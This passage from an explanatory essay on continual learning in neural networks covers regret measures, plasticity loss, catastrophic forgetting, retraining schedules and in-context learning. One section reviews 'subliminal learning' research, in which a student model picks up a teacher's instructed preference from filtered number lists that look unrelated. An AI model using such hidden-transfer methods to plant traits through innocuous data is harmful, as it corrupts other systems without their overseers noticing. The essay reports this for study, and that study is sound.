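They concede that the standard approach suits grid worlds and board games, and that it produced most of the field's progress, including programs that play Atari games and Go. These successes support settling, but they are weaker evidence about tasks in which nobody can reset the world, because the researchers chose or built tasks that allowed resets.

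### Comparing a learner with a moving target

*Three Dogmas* asks whether standard tools such as regret still apply once researchers give up the idea of a final solution. Regret is fairly easy to adapt. A version called dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of functions that may change over time.

For the coin that switches from 90% heads to 10% after 5,000 tosses, the best fixed guess is 0.5, which has a total squared loss of about 2,500 over 10,000 tosses. A strategy that guesses 0.9 before the switch and 0.1 after it has a total loss of about 900.

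| Program | Total loss | Regret against the best fixed guess | Regret against 0.9, then 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every toss | 2,500 | About 0 | 1,600 |
| Counts the last twenty | 950 | −1,550 | 50 |

The program that counts every toss did almost perfectly by the usual measure. It matched the best fixed guess, even though nobody could have identified that guess in advance. But the best fixed guess was a poor strategy compared with one that changes.

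The comparison strategy also needs a restriction. If it could change at every toss, it could guess 1 before each head and 0 before each tail, and no learner could come close to its loss of zero. So theorists limit how often or how far it may change, and a looser limit gives a weaker guarantee.

Dynamic regret works well for coins, which land the same way whatever the program guesses. But an agent's actions affect what happens to it later. For this case, Elelimy and colleagues propose deviation regret. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with some fixed policy. At each step, the measure starts from the agent's actual history and compares the expected future reward with and without the deviation. Deviation regret is the average difference over all steps. If it approaches zero for every deviation under consideration, none of those changes would have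 helped much in the situations the agent actually met.

Their example is a world with two states. Staying in state 2 earns 2 points per step, staying in state 1 earns 1 point, and moving between them loses 10. Each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier. The agent starts in state 2, where staying forever is worth 4 points. If it explores and ends up in state 1, staying there is worth 2 points, while going back is worth −10 plus half of 4, or −8. A measure that compares the agent with one that never left state 2 will keep counting its stay in state 1 as a failure. Deviation regret does not, because staying is the best the agent can do from where it is. If later rewards counted for more (a discount factor above 11/12 instead of 1/2), going back would be better, and deviation regret would penalize an agent that stayed.

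Elelimy and colleagues accept that their measure, deviation regret, cannot rank agents. Suppose an agent's first move, made without any information, leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. Ranking agents by total reward would favour whichever agent happened to choose the easy game. Deviation regret measures only how well each agent adapted to the game it got, so it cannot be used to compare agents that got different games.

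Estimating deviation regret may be a bigger practical problem. The agent has only followed its own policy, so the method reweights its experience to imitate the alternative. Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate eventually becomes accurate if the agent always gives every action at least some minimum probability c. But a single weight can be as large as (1/c)^H, where H is the number of steps the method looks ahead. With c = 0.1 and H = 10, a weight can reach ten billion, so the estimate could take a very long time to become accurate.

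### When continued updating makes things worse

The experiment in the same paper shows that an agent can stop learning even when its update rule stays on. Elelimy and colleagues took Swimmer, a standard simulation in which an agent learns to propel a jointed body through fluid, and removed the resets. They trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 50 million steps in each of ten runs. In every run the agent learned for a while and then failed, and by 20 million steps all ten had stopped learning.

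The researchers also saved snapshots of each agent's network during training. After an agent failed, its best snapshot almost always had a higher estimated return than the agent itself, starting from the same situations. In those cases, the agent had found a better policy and then lost it with further training. One possible cause is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things.

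This doesn't prove that freezing is the right policy for Swimmer. Elelimy and colleagues picked the best snapshot afterwards, while a designer who froze the agent at an arbitrary moment might have kept a bad one. The PPO settings were also the usual ones for this family of simulations, most of which have resets, so other settings might have delayed the failure. Still, the tracking formula assumes that the learner responds to its millionth measurement exactly as it did to its first, which may not be true of a neural network.

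Updating can also fail less dramatically. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) compares frozen systems for detecting anomalies in streams of measurements with versions that keep updating on new data. The researchers used the benchmark's labels to ensure that the updating versions learned only from normal data, an advantage that real systems lack. Even so, updating brought a clear gain in only 90 of 180 combinations of dataset, training method and random seed. The median effect on the detection score was only 0.0033, but individual effects ranged from −0.22 to +0.58.

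The result may even depend on when the experimenter stops counting. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on long series of connected tasks, compares agents that update themselves between turns with agents that keep their stored work but don't update. For one agent, the updating version was 4.30 points ahead a quarter of the way through, 4.68 points behind halfway through and 1.23 points ahead at the end.

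### Retraining on a schedule

In many working systems, engineers train a model, use it unchanged for a while, and then replace it with one trained on newer data. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a typical case, a model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. The system retrains the model every night, with no planned end, on the last 30 days of data (about 750,000 job attempts) and saves each version as a snapshot that nobody can alter.

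We can use the drifting target to estimate how much accuracy this loses. Suppose each new snapshot starts out as good as the tracker with α = 0.1. Its error starts at 0.105 and grows by 0.01 with each step it stays in use. The average error is then 0.125 if the snapshot is replaced every 5 steps, 0.20 if it is replaced every 20, and 0.60 if it is replaced every 100. If the target drifts gradually, frequent retraining should do almost as well as continual updating, and the choice depends mainly on how much computing each requires and on access to recent data.

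*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) finds that models for a semiconductor materials process deteriorate quickly without retraining in practically all the scenarios tested. A simple regular schedule is sufficient if it is frequent enough, and accuracy improves almost steadily with more frequent retraining. The paper recommends retraining periodically, for example after every five batches of material.

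The choice of retraining data matters as well as the schedule. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) compares several retraining strategies on deliberately shifted data. Retraining on a sliding window of recent examples gave the lowest errors for most types of model. For a model that predicts from the most similar past cases, it cut the average error from 0.515 to 0.422.

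Engineers can also wait to retrain a model until a statistical test detects a change. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tested this on district heating demand from 2021 to 2024. Averaged over eight forecasting setups, retraining beat the static models every year, and its advantage grew from an initial 4.4%. Retraining the whole set took about three minutes. However, the benefit varied between models and was not consistently larger in years with more detected changes.

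All of these results favour replacing old snapshots, but none shows that continual updating would do better still. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It studies monitors that predict whether a robot's attempt at a task is about to fail, and measures how well they rank failed attempts above successful ones after an unannounced change of task or control software. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In simulation, a continually updated monitor beat a detect-and-reset monitor on all five test suites, by 0.024 to 0.082. It also beat a frozen monitor on four of them, though on the suite chosen in advance as the main test, the 95% interval for that advantage reaches zero. The frozen monitor came first on the remaining suite.

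A factory can need old and new knowledge at the same time, which is harder than following a drifting target. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studies five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. New configurations keep entering production while older ones stay in use, so a model that follows only the latest data will get worse at the older ones, which researchers call forgetting. Feuerriegel uses continual learning methods that aim to add the new configurations without losing the old, and reports cost-related indicators more than 40% lower than with the alternatives.

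The study does not support constant updating as such, because two of the losing methods, online learning and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data), also kept adapting. It also doesn't show whether periodic retraining would do as well, since the abstract does not name full retraining among the baselines. According to the abstract, keeping all the sensor data and repeatedly retraining on it is often infeasible because the machines produce too much. Keeping only the last 30 days of data would solve the storage problem, but it could drop the data on an older configuration that the factory makes only occasionally.

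## What two systems with the same outputs can still differ in

Engineers who replace an old model with a retrained one usually compare the two by their outputs. The outputs come from f, but a learner that will keep learning also has an update rule, g. Two states s and s′ may give the same output for every input:

f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every x

After the same new experience e, they may nevertheless compute different functions:

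f(x, g(s, e)) ≠ f(x, g(s′, e)) for some x

The coin program that counts every toss can give the same estimate in different states. Three heads in four tosses and 300 heads in 400 both give 0.75, but if the next toss is a tail, the estimate drops to 0.60 in the first case and 0.748 in the second. NARS would report this difference as confidence (0.80 against 0.998), so its user can see how easily an answer will change. Neural networks don't normally report anything comparable, and the differences between their states are much harder to read.

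### Two weights and one training step

A network with two weights, a and b, and the output y = abx is enough to show the effect. Suppose the right output for x = 1 is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. With a step size of 0.001, gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

change in a = 0.001 × (2 − ab) × b

change in b = 0.001 × (2 − ab) × a

The balanced state (1, 1) and the lopsided state (10, 0.1) both have the product ab = 1, so they compute the same function, y = x. Both are wrong by 1 on the training example.

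| | Balanced state | Lopsided state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Weights after the step | 1.001 and 1.001 | 10.0001 and 0.11 |
| Product before | 1 | 1 |
| Product after | 1.002 | 1.100 |

One step moves the product by about 0.001 × (2 − ab) × (a² + b²). The sum a² + b² is 2 in the balanced state and just over 100 in the lopsided one, so the lopsided network learns about fifty times faster. It needs 22 steps to bring the product to 1.9, while the balanced network needs about 740.

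The lopsided state isn't always better. With a step size of 0.03, its product jumps from 1 to about 4, then to about −2, and the error doubles each time. The balanced network's product moves to 1.06 and continues towards 2. Which state learns better depends on the update rule, and y alone doesn't show which state a network is in.

### A head start that hurts

Researchers noticed the problem in real networks when they tried to save training time. A company that receives new data every day might save time by starting each day's training from the previous day's weights instead of random ones. Ash and Adams (2019) tested this shortcut in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained one network on half of a set of images until it stopped improving, then trained it on the whole set. For comparison, they trained another network on the whole set from random weights.

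Both kinds of network ended up fitting the training images about equally well, but the warm-started ones usually did worse on images held back for testing. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. ResNet is an 18-layer image network, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches, and Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

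| Network, data and method | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet, SVHN, Adam | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10, SGD | 40.5 | 39.6 |

Logistic regression, a simple model with a convex loss, was barely affected, but a few passes through the first half of the data were enough to harm the ResNet. When Ash and Adams added images 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as the data accumulated. They did not use two standard aids, altered copies of the training images and a planned reduction of the step size, so the gap might be smaller in a well-tuned system.

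After the first half of training, the network classifies images far better than one with random weights, but it is a worse starting point. Ranking the two as starting points by their current functions would therefore give the wrong order. Their outputs are very different, though, so this isn't an example of two systems with the same function.

Ash and Adams's remedy is to multiply every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and add a little noise before each new round of training. Take a network with three layers of weights, no bias terms or normalisation, and hidden units that pass on positive signals and output zero otherwise. Multiplying its weights by 0.6 multiplies its final scores by 0.6³, or 0.216, so two classes with scores of 10 and 5 now get 2.16 and 1.08. The highest-scoring class stays the same for every possible image, but in this example the network's confidence in it falls from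 99% to 75%.

The shrunken network makes the same decisions as before but learns differently from the next batch. Ash and Adams found that new images produce much larger gradients than old ones in a warm-started network, because the network already fits the old ones almost perfectly. Shrinking raises the loss on old images, which makes the gradients more even. With λ = 0.6, the ResNet in the 1,000-image experiment matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch and trained much faster.

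### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Warm starting involves more data of the same kind. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied what happens when the task itself keeps changing. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early version of their work, trains networks on a series of thousands of tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The later version, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), reports that standard methods gradually get worse at learning new tasks, until they do no better than a shallow network. They found this across many variations of network and algorithm, and in reinforcement learning too.

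According to *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), a network has lost plasticity when it can no longer learn new information as effectively as a freshly initialised network of the same design. This definition compares how well two states learn under the same update rule, regardless of how well the old network performs its present task.

Dead units were an early suspected cause of networks losing their ability to learn. A dead unit outputs zero for every input, so it adds nothing to the answer. Its gradient is also zero, so training can't revive it. A live unit whose outgoing weight happens to be zero also adds nothing to the answer, so replacing the dead unit with this one leaves the network's function unchanged. But the live unit's outgoing weight has a gradient, so training can start using the unit as soon as it would help. A network with a thousand dead units can therefore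 have the same outputs as one with a thousand idle live units, but less room to learn.

This suggests resetting units that have fallen out of use as a remedy. Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which combines ordinary gradient descent with constantly reinitialising selected units. They report that it solves the problem in their supervised experiments.

Later work suggests that dead units are only part of the cause. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites research from 2023 showing that the number of dead units is an unreliable guide to lost plasticity. It also describes a 2025 study of reinforcement learning agents in which a large share of the dormant units (those that are almost never active) were in the layer that receives the long list of numbers produced by the image-processing part. Giving that layer fewer inputs reduced the number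 of dormant units.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar concentration of dormant units in small language models. More than 95% of the units in the eighth layer of a 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% of those in the tenth layer of a 106-million-parameter model. A 12-million-parameter model lost plasticity without an increase in such units, so dormant units can't fully explain the loss.

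*SingularClip* (2026) lists two further mechanisms that can make networks computing the same function learn differently from then on. One comes from normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by ten leaves the output unchanged, but it makes the gradient ten times smaller. Because the weights are also ten times larger, a plain gradient descent step of the same size changes the function a hundred times less. Weights often grow during training, and when they do, the network learns more slowly.

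The other mechanism lies outside the weights. The optimizer Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set the size of the next step. After a change of task, these averages are out of date. Two networks may have identical weights but different averages, so a copy of the weights can leave out part of the learner's state. Engineers can reset the averages from time to time, or tune Adam so that less carries over.

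*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) looks instead at the curvature of the loss, which can flatten in so many directions that few useful updates remain. Researchers have not agreed on a single cause, and there may not be one. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity matters less when the world changes gradually, which suggests that experiments with sudden switches between tasks may overstate the problem for many practical uses.

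The most relevant evidence on outputs comes from *AltNet* (2025), which tracked reinforcement learning agents trained with a standard method called SAC. Their weights grew, more of their units went dormant and their internal responses became less varied, even while their reward at first appeared stable.

### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

A network can also learn a new task well but become much worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the tasks share weights, and gradient descent adjusts those weights to fit only the examples currently in the data.

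How much a network forgets depends on its state as well as on the tasks. Consider a network with two inputs and the output

y = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

In the network's balanced state, the weights v, w₁ and w₂ are all 1. In its lopsided state, v is 10, and w₁ and w₂ are both 0.1. The network computes x₁ + x₂ in either state. The old task is to output 1 for the input (0, 1), which the network already does in both states. The new task is to output 2 for the input (1, 0). From each state, the network then trains on the new task alone, in small steps, until it outputs 2.

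| | Balanced state | Lopsided state |
|---|---|---|
| v after training | 1.414 | 10.0015 |
| w₁ after training | 1.414 | 0.2 |
| Answer to the new task | 2 | 2 |
| Answer to the old task | 1.414 | 1.0002 |

The two networks start with the same function and learn the same new fact from the same example, but only the lopsided one keeps its old answer nearly intact. The old answer depends on v and w₂, and w₂ never changes because its input is zero during the new training. In the balanced network, v and w₁ change equally, which throws the old answer off by 41%. In the lopsided network, almost all of the change is in w₁, so v and the old answer barely change.

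A designer could protect the old task by fixing v. This works here, but if a later task required every output to double, the network would have to relearn each w separately instead of changing one weight. Fixing all three weights would prevent all forgetting, but it would also prevent all learning. Resetting units has the opposite drawback. In *AltNet*, a full reset restores small weights and active units, but resetting a network's weights also erases whatever skill they held. Replaying old examples during new training avoids some of this conflict, if the examples have been kept. At the Bosch factories in Feuerriegel's study, the machines produced too much data to keep easily.

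Ash and Adams found the same conflict when they tried twelve combinations of batch size and step size. Some warm-started networks matched fresh ones on the test images, but their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, and they took about as long to train as fresh networks. They seem to have regained their ability to learn well by forgetting the first round. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) addresses both problems together, which makes sense because a remedy for one can easily make the other worse.

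### One skull and two ways of drawing it

Networks with the same outputs may differ in how they organise what they know, as well as in how fast or how safely they learn. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that each take a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and return the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel draws an image that shows its output for every input on the grid. The activity of each internal neuron can be drawn in the same way.

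One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw fifteen images and picked the most interesting ones as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them to produce a new generation. Nobody set a target in advance. Over many generations, visitors arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layered design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, and the two images look identical.

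The two networks are organized very differently inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and the neurons before it are disorganized. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights. Changing some weights in the bred network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, and the image was still a skull, while changing any weight in the trained network only distorted the image.

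"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. The paper hypothesises that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too, and that they hinder generalisation, creativity and further learning.

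The skull images support the first half of this claim much better than the second. Kumar and colleagues found that the disorder persists with a more common type of neuron and when they describe the neurons' activity in different coordinates, and that two other images show the same pattern. The paper shows favourable examples of the weight changes, but they published the full set. However, they changed single weights by hand, whereas gradient descent moves all the weights together in a direction that reduces the loss. A network that responds badly to single changes might therefore still learn a new face quickly.

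The comparison is also unusual. Visitors chose the bred network's ancestors for their appeal, and symmetry had emerged long before the skull did. The trained network was trained on one image, and nothing in its training rewarded the ability to produce others. Kumar and colleagues themselves ask whether a network trained to draw many skulls would learn symmetry. They present the work as a position paper in a toy domain and don't claim that breeding is a better training method.

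Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed in all three with chickens, ducks and geese, which might mean that it had two separate procedures for the same sum. Later models pass this test. Kumar and colleagues correctly point out that these models could be using either a unified procedure or separate ones that cover more cases. But this also means that a correct answer can't count against their hypothesis, and only examining the model's internals could settle the question.

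Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, put the separation between function and organisation on a firmer footing. They study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so the output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and W₁x is the hidden activity. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity but leaves every output unchanged. The two states of y = abx are the simplest case, with Q = 10. In a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solve the task perfectly and produce hidden activity that forms the shape of an elephant when plotted as points.

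They also found that requiring a network to cope with noise in its weights rules out such oddities, but requiring it to cope with noisy inputs or generalise well to new ones does not. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of how a network organises its knowledge. If each weight in y = abx receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the output at x = 1 varies by about 0.014 in the balanced state and 0.1 in the lopsided one. The sum a² + b² determines both this sensitivity and the speed of learning, so the lopsided network is fragile for the same reason that it learned in 22 steps.

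*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the fractured networks in similar terms, saying that two representations can be equivalent when someone only observes them but differ when someone intervenes on them.

### What the same data teaches depends on the student

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they named subliminal learning, in which a "student" network picks up a skill or preference from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Their simplest experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) gives the details of one version:

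1. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and thirteen outputs. Ten are for the digits, and three are auxiliary outputs with no meaning.
2. The teacher and the student start with the same random weights.
3. The teacher trains on digits, using only the ten digit outputs.
4. The student then trains on 60,000 images of random noise, and its only task is to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs.

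Cloud and colleagues' student never sees a digit or a label in training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student still classified more than 50% of the test digits correctly, where guessing gives 10%.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller network and varied the starting weights. The student scored 75.16% with the teacher's starting weights and 9.52%, no better than guessing, with different ones. It scored 8.37% when training could change only the auxiliary output weights and not the layer shared with the digit outputs.

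The starting weights matter because the digit outputs and the auxiliary outputs both draw on the same hidden layer. Learning digits changes that layer, and this shifts the auxiliary outputs. A simplified version of the explanation by Li and colleagues considers one auxiliary output h and small changes only. Let Δ be the change that digit training made to the teacher's weights, and let ∇h be the gradient of h at the common starting point. The teacher's auxiliary output then differs from the student's by ∇h·Δ, and gradient descent moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of

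(∇h·Δ) ∇h

The dot product of the student's step with Δ measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. It is a positive multiple of (∇h·Δ)², which can't be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. If the student starts from different weights, its gradient is different, the product is no longer a multiple of a square, and the student may move towards the teacher or away from it.

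The two students started with different random weights, so they computed different functions from the outset. But neither could recognise digits, so they would have scored about the same on a test of that skill. After training on the same noise images and teacher outputs, one student could read digits and the other had learned nothing about them.

In the language-model version of the experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to have a preference, such as loving cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number, train a student model on the lists, and ask the student for its favourite animal. When Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, the student chose the cat in 3.1% of answers before training and 91.1% afterwards. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference chose it in 2.9%.

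This version of the effect depends on how the model is trained and prompted. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added component. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of that component and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's opening instructions. In one test, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training but 12.9% without any instructions, compared with the model's normal rate of 8.9%.

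LoRA can't fully explain the effect, because the MNIST students had no LoRA component. The effect may also have different mechanisms in language models and MNIST networks. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the language-model effect to a fixed direction that training adds to the model's internal activity, and finds that the corresponding change in the MNIST network leaves the student's accuracy close to chance.

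Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, directly tested whether language models need a common starting point. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student, and measured by how many percentage points those students exceeded their matched controls. In the table, "data" means the order of the training data for Pythia and the choice of texts for OLMo.

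| Teacher and student have | Pythia: share of students | Pythia: median increase | OLMo: share of students | OLMo: median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in common | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same start, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different start, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different start and data | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Some transfer remained after every change, including changes of size and design, so the models don't need to share starting weights. Sharing them still makes a large difference in Pythia, while in OLMo, sharing training texts mattered at least as much. Tang and colleagues also got the effect in a small Pythia model when they trained all its weights. This contradicts the general claim by Nief and colleagues, who used much larger models that had already learned to follow instructions.

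Part of the signal was how often each number appeared in the teachers' lists. When Tang and colleagues replaced the Pythia teachers' lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. For OLMo, the range was 5% to 36%. Frequencies might pass between unrelated models more easily than a pattern that depends on particular weights, but the experiments don't prove that they account for the transfer between such models.

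Two other results show more directly that models with similar present behaviour can differ in their later effects. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference through invented documents and varied only where the documents stated it. Teachers trained with the preference at the start of each document were about as biased as those trained with it at the end, but passed on much less of the bias. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared barely changed the model's preferences but made the transfer substantially stronger. In both cases, a model's answers about its favourite animal were a poor guide to what it would teach or learn.

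### Stable behaviour in a changing brain

Neuroscientists have found an apparently similar separation in animals. Driscoll and colleagues recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that ran through a T-shaped maze. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* summarises their finding that many neurons gradually shifted the place in the maze to which they responded most, even in mice that already performed almost perfectly. A decoder, a program that infers the mouse's situation from its neural activity, did worse and worse on later days when trained on the first day's recordings. Researchers call this representational drift and have since seen it in brain areas for smell, vision and memory.

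One explanation is that much of the drift has no effect on behaviour. Suppose a later brain area adds the activity of two neurons. If their activity changes from 6 and 4 to 3 and 7, the sum is still 10. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes such changes as drift in a "null coding space", and a brain with many redundant neurons can change in many such ways. Another possibility is that the hidden activity and its readout change together, as in Braun and colleagues' networks. In a brain, this would require some process that keeps adjusting the readout.

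Why the activity drifts is less clear. *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, a review, lists three proposals: drift is a flaw that the brain has to compensate for, it allows continual learning, or it marks when an experience took place. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* adds that drift might protect against overfitting, which means learning the accidental details of particular examples. In the visual cortex of mice, the most active neurons tend to become less active over the following days. This resembles what happens in an artificial network under dropout, a training technique that reduces overfitting by switching off random units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, but the resemblance is only a hint that drift serves the same purpose.

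Elapsed time, rather than practice, seems to cause the slow drift in neural responses, at least in the prefrontal cortex. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* compared recordings made a week apart in trained mice, with either daily practice or a complete break from the task in between. The responses changed by a similar amount in both cases, whereas drift caused by practice should have slowed during the break. This doesn't rule out learning in general as the cause, since mice still have other experiences during a break. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism for drift that requires no change in the connections between neurons.

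Some of the drift may also reflect differences in the input. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* finds that part of it comes from changes in how an animal takes in what it sees, so the same image did not always provide quite the same input.

Drift is good evidence that stable behaviour does not require a fixed internal state, but it does not yet show that the changed brain would learn differently. To test this, researchers would have to teach animals something new at different stages of drift and compare how they learn, while ruling out the effects of age and practice.

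### When the function is enough

A defender of the function-fitting account can accept all these results and reply that they don't matter to most users. If nobody ever changes the two skull networks, they are interchangeable, because both will keep drawing the same skull. When a system is frozen, f at the frozen state determines every answer, so knowing the system's history adds nothing to the prediction. This reply is correct, and it applies to much of machine learning as people use it.

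Hidden differences between systems with the same outputs don't matter even for some systems that change. If engineers train each night's model from fresh random weights, any plasticity left in last night's model is irrelevant, because the new model doesn't inherit its state. The differences matter when a change starts from the existing weights, as in warm starting, fine-tuning or continual updating. They can also matter when nobody intends the system to learn. If an engineer rounds the weights to whole numbers to save memory, the balanced network still computes y = x, but the lopsided one ends up with weights of 10 and 0 and outputs zero for every input.

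The defender may rightly add that f, g and the full state together would predict all of this, just as the whole-life function predicts every answer that NARS gives. But that description includes more than the function the system computes now. A company that buys a frozen spam filter needs to know only how it sorts mail. If the company plans to keep training the filter on its own messages, it should also copy the filter, train the copy for a while, and see what it learns and forgets.

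## What a language model learns after training

The developer of a large language model usually freezes its weights before release, and nothing a user types changes them. The model's answers can still change during a conversation. If a user explains an invented word in the first message, the model can use it correctly in the tenth. The system seems to be learning even though nobody is fitting a function any more.

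### The context as state

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. From its weights and its context (the instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents) it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again:

next token = f(context)

next context = context + next token + any new input

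The frozen weights are part of f. The context is the state, and the update rule only appends text. The same context always gives the same probabilities, so the frozen model is a fixed function of its context. Within one conversation, the history-function argument applies almost literally, because the context is the history. Most learners have to compress their history, but a language model can keep all of it until it reaches the maximum length, called the context window. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, puts the window of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, at roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels.

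Programs also store the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache. This saves time but adds nothing to the state, since the program could recompute the cache from the context and the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, draws a similar distinction. In its account, the weights hold a general procedure learned during pretraining, the main phase of training on large amounts of text, and the network's temporary activity holds what the network has extracted from the current prompt.

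Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning. It depends on the model's weights as well as the text. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two versions of a model were told that an invented person, Trrrrqe, lived in an invented city, Kjheergg, and were asked in the same prompt where Trrrrqe lived. The base model correctly answered "Kjheergg". The fine-tuned version answered "Qtbnaaa", presumably because it had learned to link Trrrrqe with that name in fine-tuning.

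### How fixed weights can hold a learning procedure

In 2016, Yan Duan and colleagues used a method called RL² to show how training can put a learning procedure inside a network. They trained a recurrent network on many small reinforcement learning problems, such as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. At each step, the network received its previous action and reward. Its internal activity carried over between attempts at the same problem, and they reset it when a new problem began.

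Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts at a problem. A network can do well on this measure only if it uses the early attempts to find out which machine pays best, and then plays that machine. After training, the weights could stay frozen and the network would still explore a new row of machines and settle on a good one. The slow outer process had in effect searched for an update rule, and the fast inner process applied it. (One of Duan's co-authors was Ilya Sutskever, who appears below on the sceptical side of the dispute about language models.)

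Language model pretraining has a similar structure, though nobody designed it that way. Each document has its own names, style and subject, and a model predicts the later parts better if it picks these up from the earlier ones.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues gave a concrete account of how this could work in 2022. They studied the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and worked out weights with which one of its layers carries out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. A prompt with two examples is enough to follow the arithmetic:

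1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → ?

Suppose a conventional learner assumes that y = wx and starts with w = 0. It reduces half the total squared error with a step size of 0.1:

w ← w + 0.1 × sum of (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

The first step gives w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the learner's output for an input of 3 is 3.

A transformer gets the same answer through attention, which compares each position in a text with the others and adds up their contents, weighted by the comparison. In this simplified version, the comparison is the product of the two inputs.

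1. The query, 3, gets a comparison score of 3 × 1 = 3 with the first example and 3 × 2 = 6 with the second.
2. The layer weights the examples' outputs by these scores and adds them: 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30.
3. The layer's weights include the factor 0.1, so the result is 3.
4. The same calculation at the two example positions gives 1 and 2. The layer subtracts these from the correct outputs, 2 and 4, which leaves errors of 1 and 2 for the next layer to work on.
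5. The second layer repeats the procedure on the errors and adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, which brings the answer to 4.5.

Every further layer halves the remaining error. The same weights also handle a prompt with a different rule:

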